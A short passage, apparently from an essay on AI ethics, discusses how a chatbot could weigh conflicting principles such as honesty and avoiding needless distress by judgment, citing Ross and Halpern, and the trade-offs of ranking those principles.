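The system can instead apply written principles by judgment, without fitting a score. A chatbot that must be honest and must avoid causing needless distress would have to decide what to say about the affair in light of the details, much as Ross thought people should handle conflicting duties. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must still use discretion when principles conflict. A developer can reduce that discretion by ranking the principles, but then a trivial breach of the first may outweigh a serious breach of the second. Without a ranking, the principles can all remain in force, but nobody reading them can be sure what advice the woman will get.
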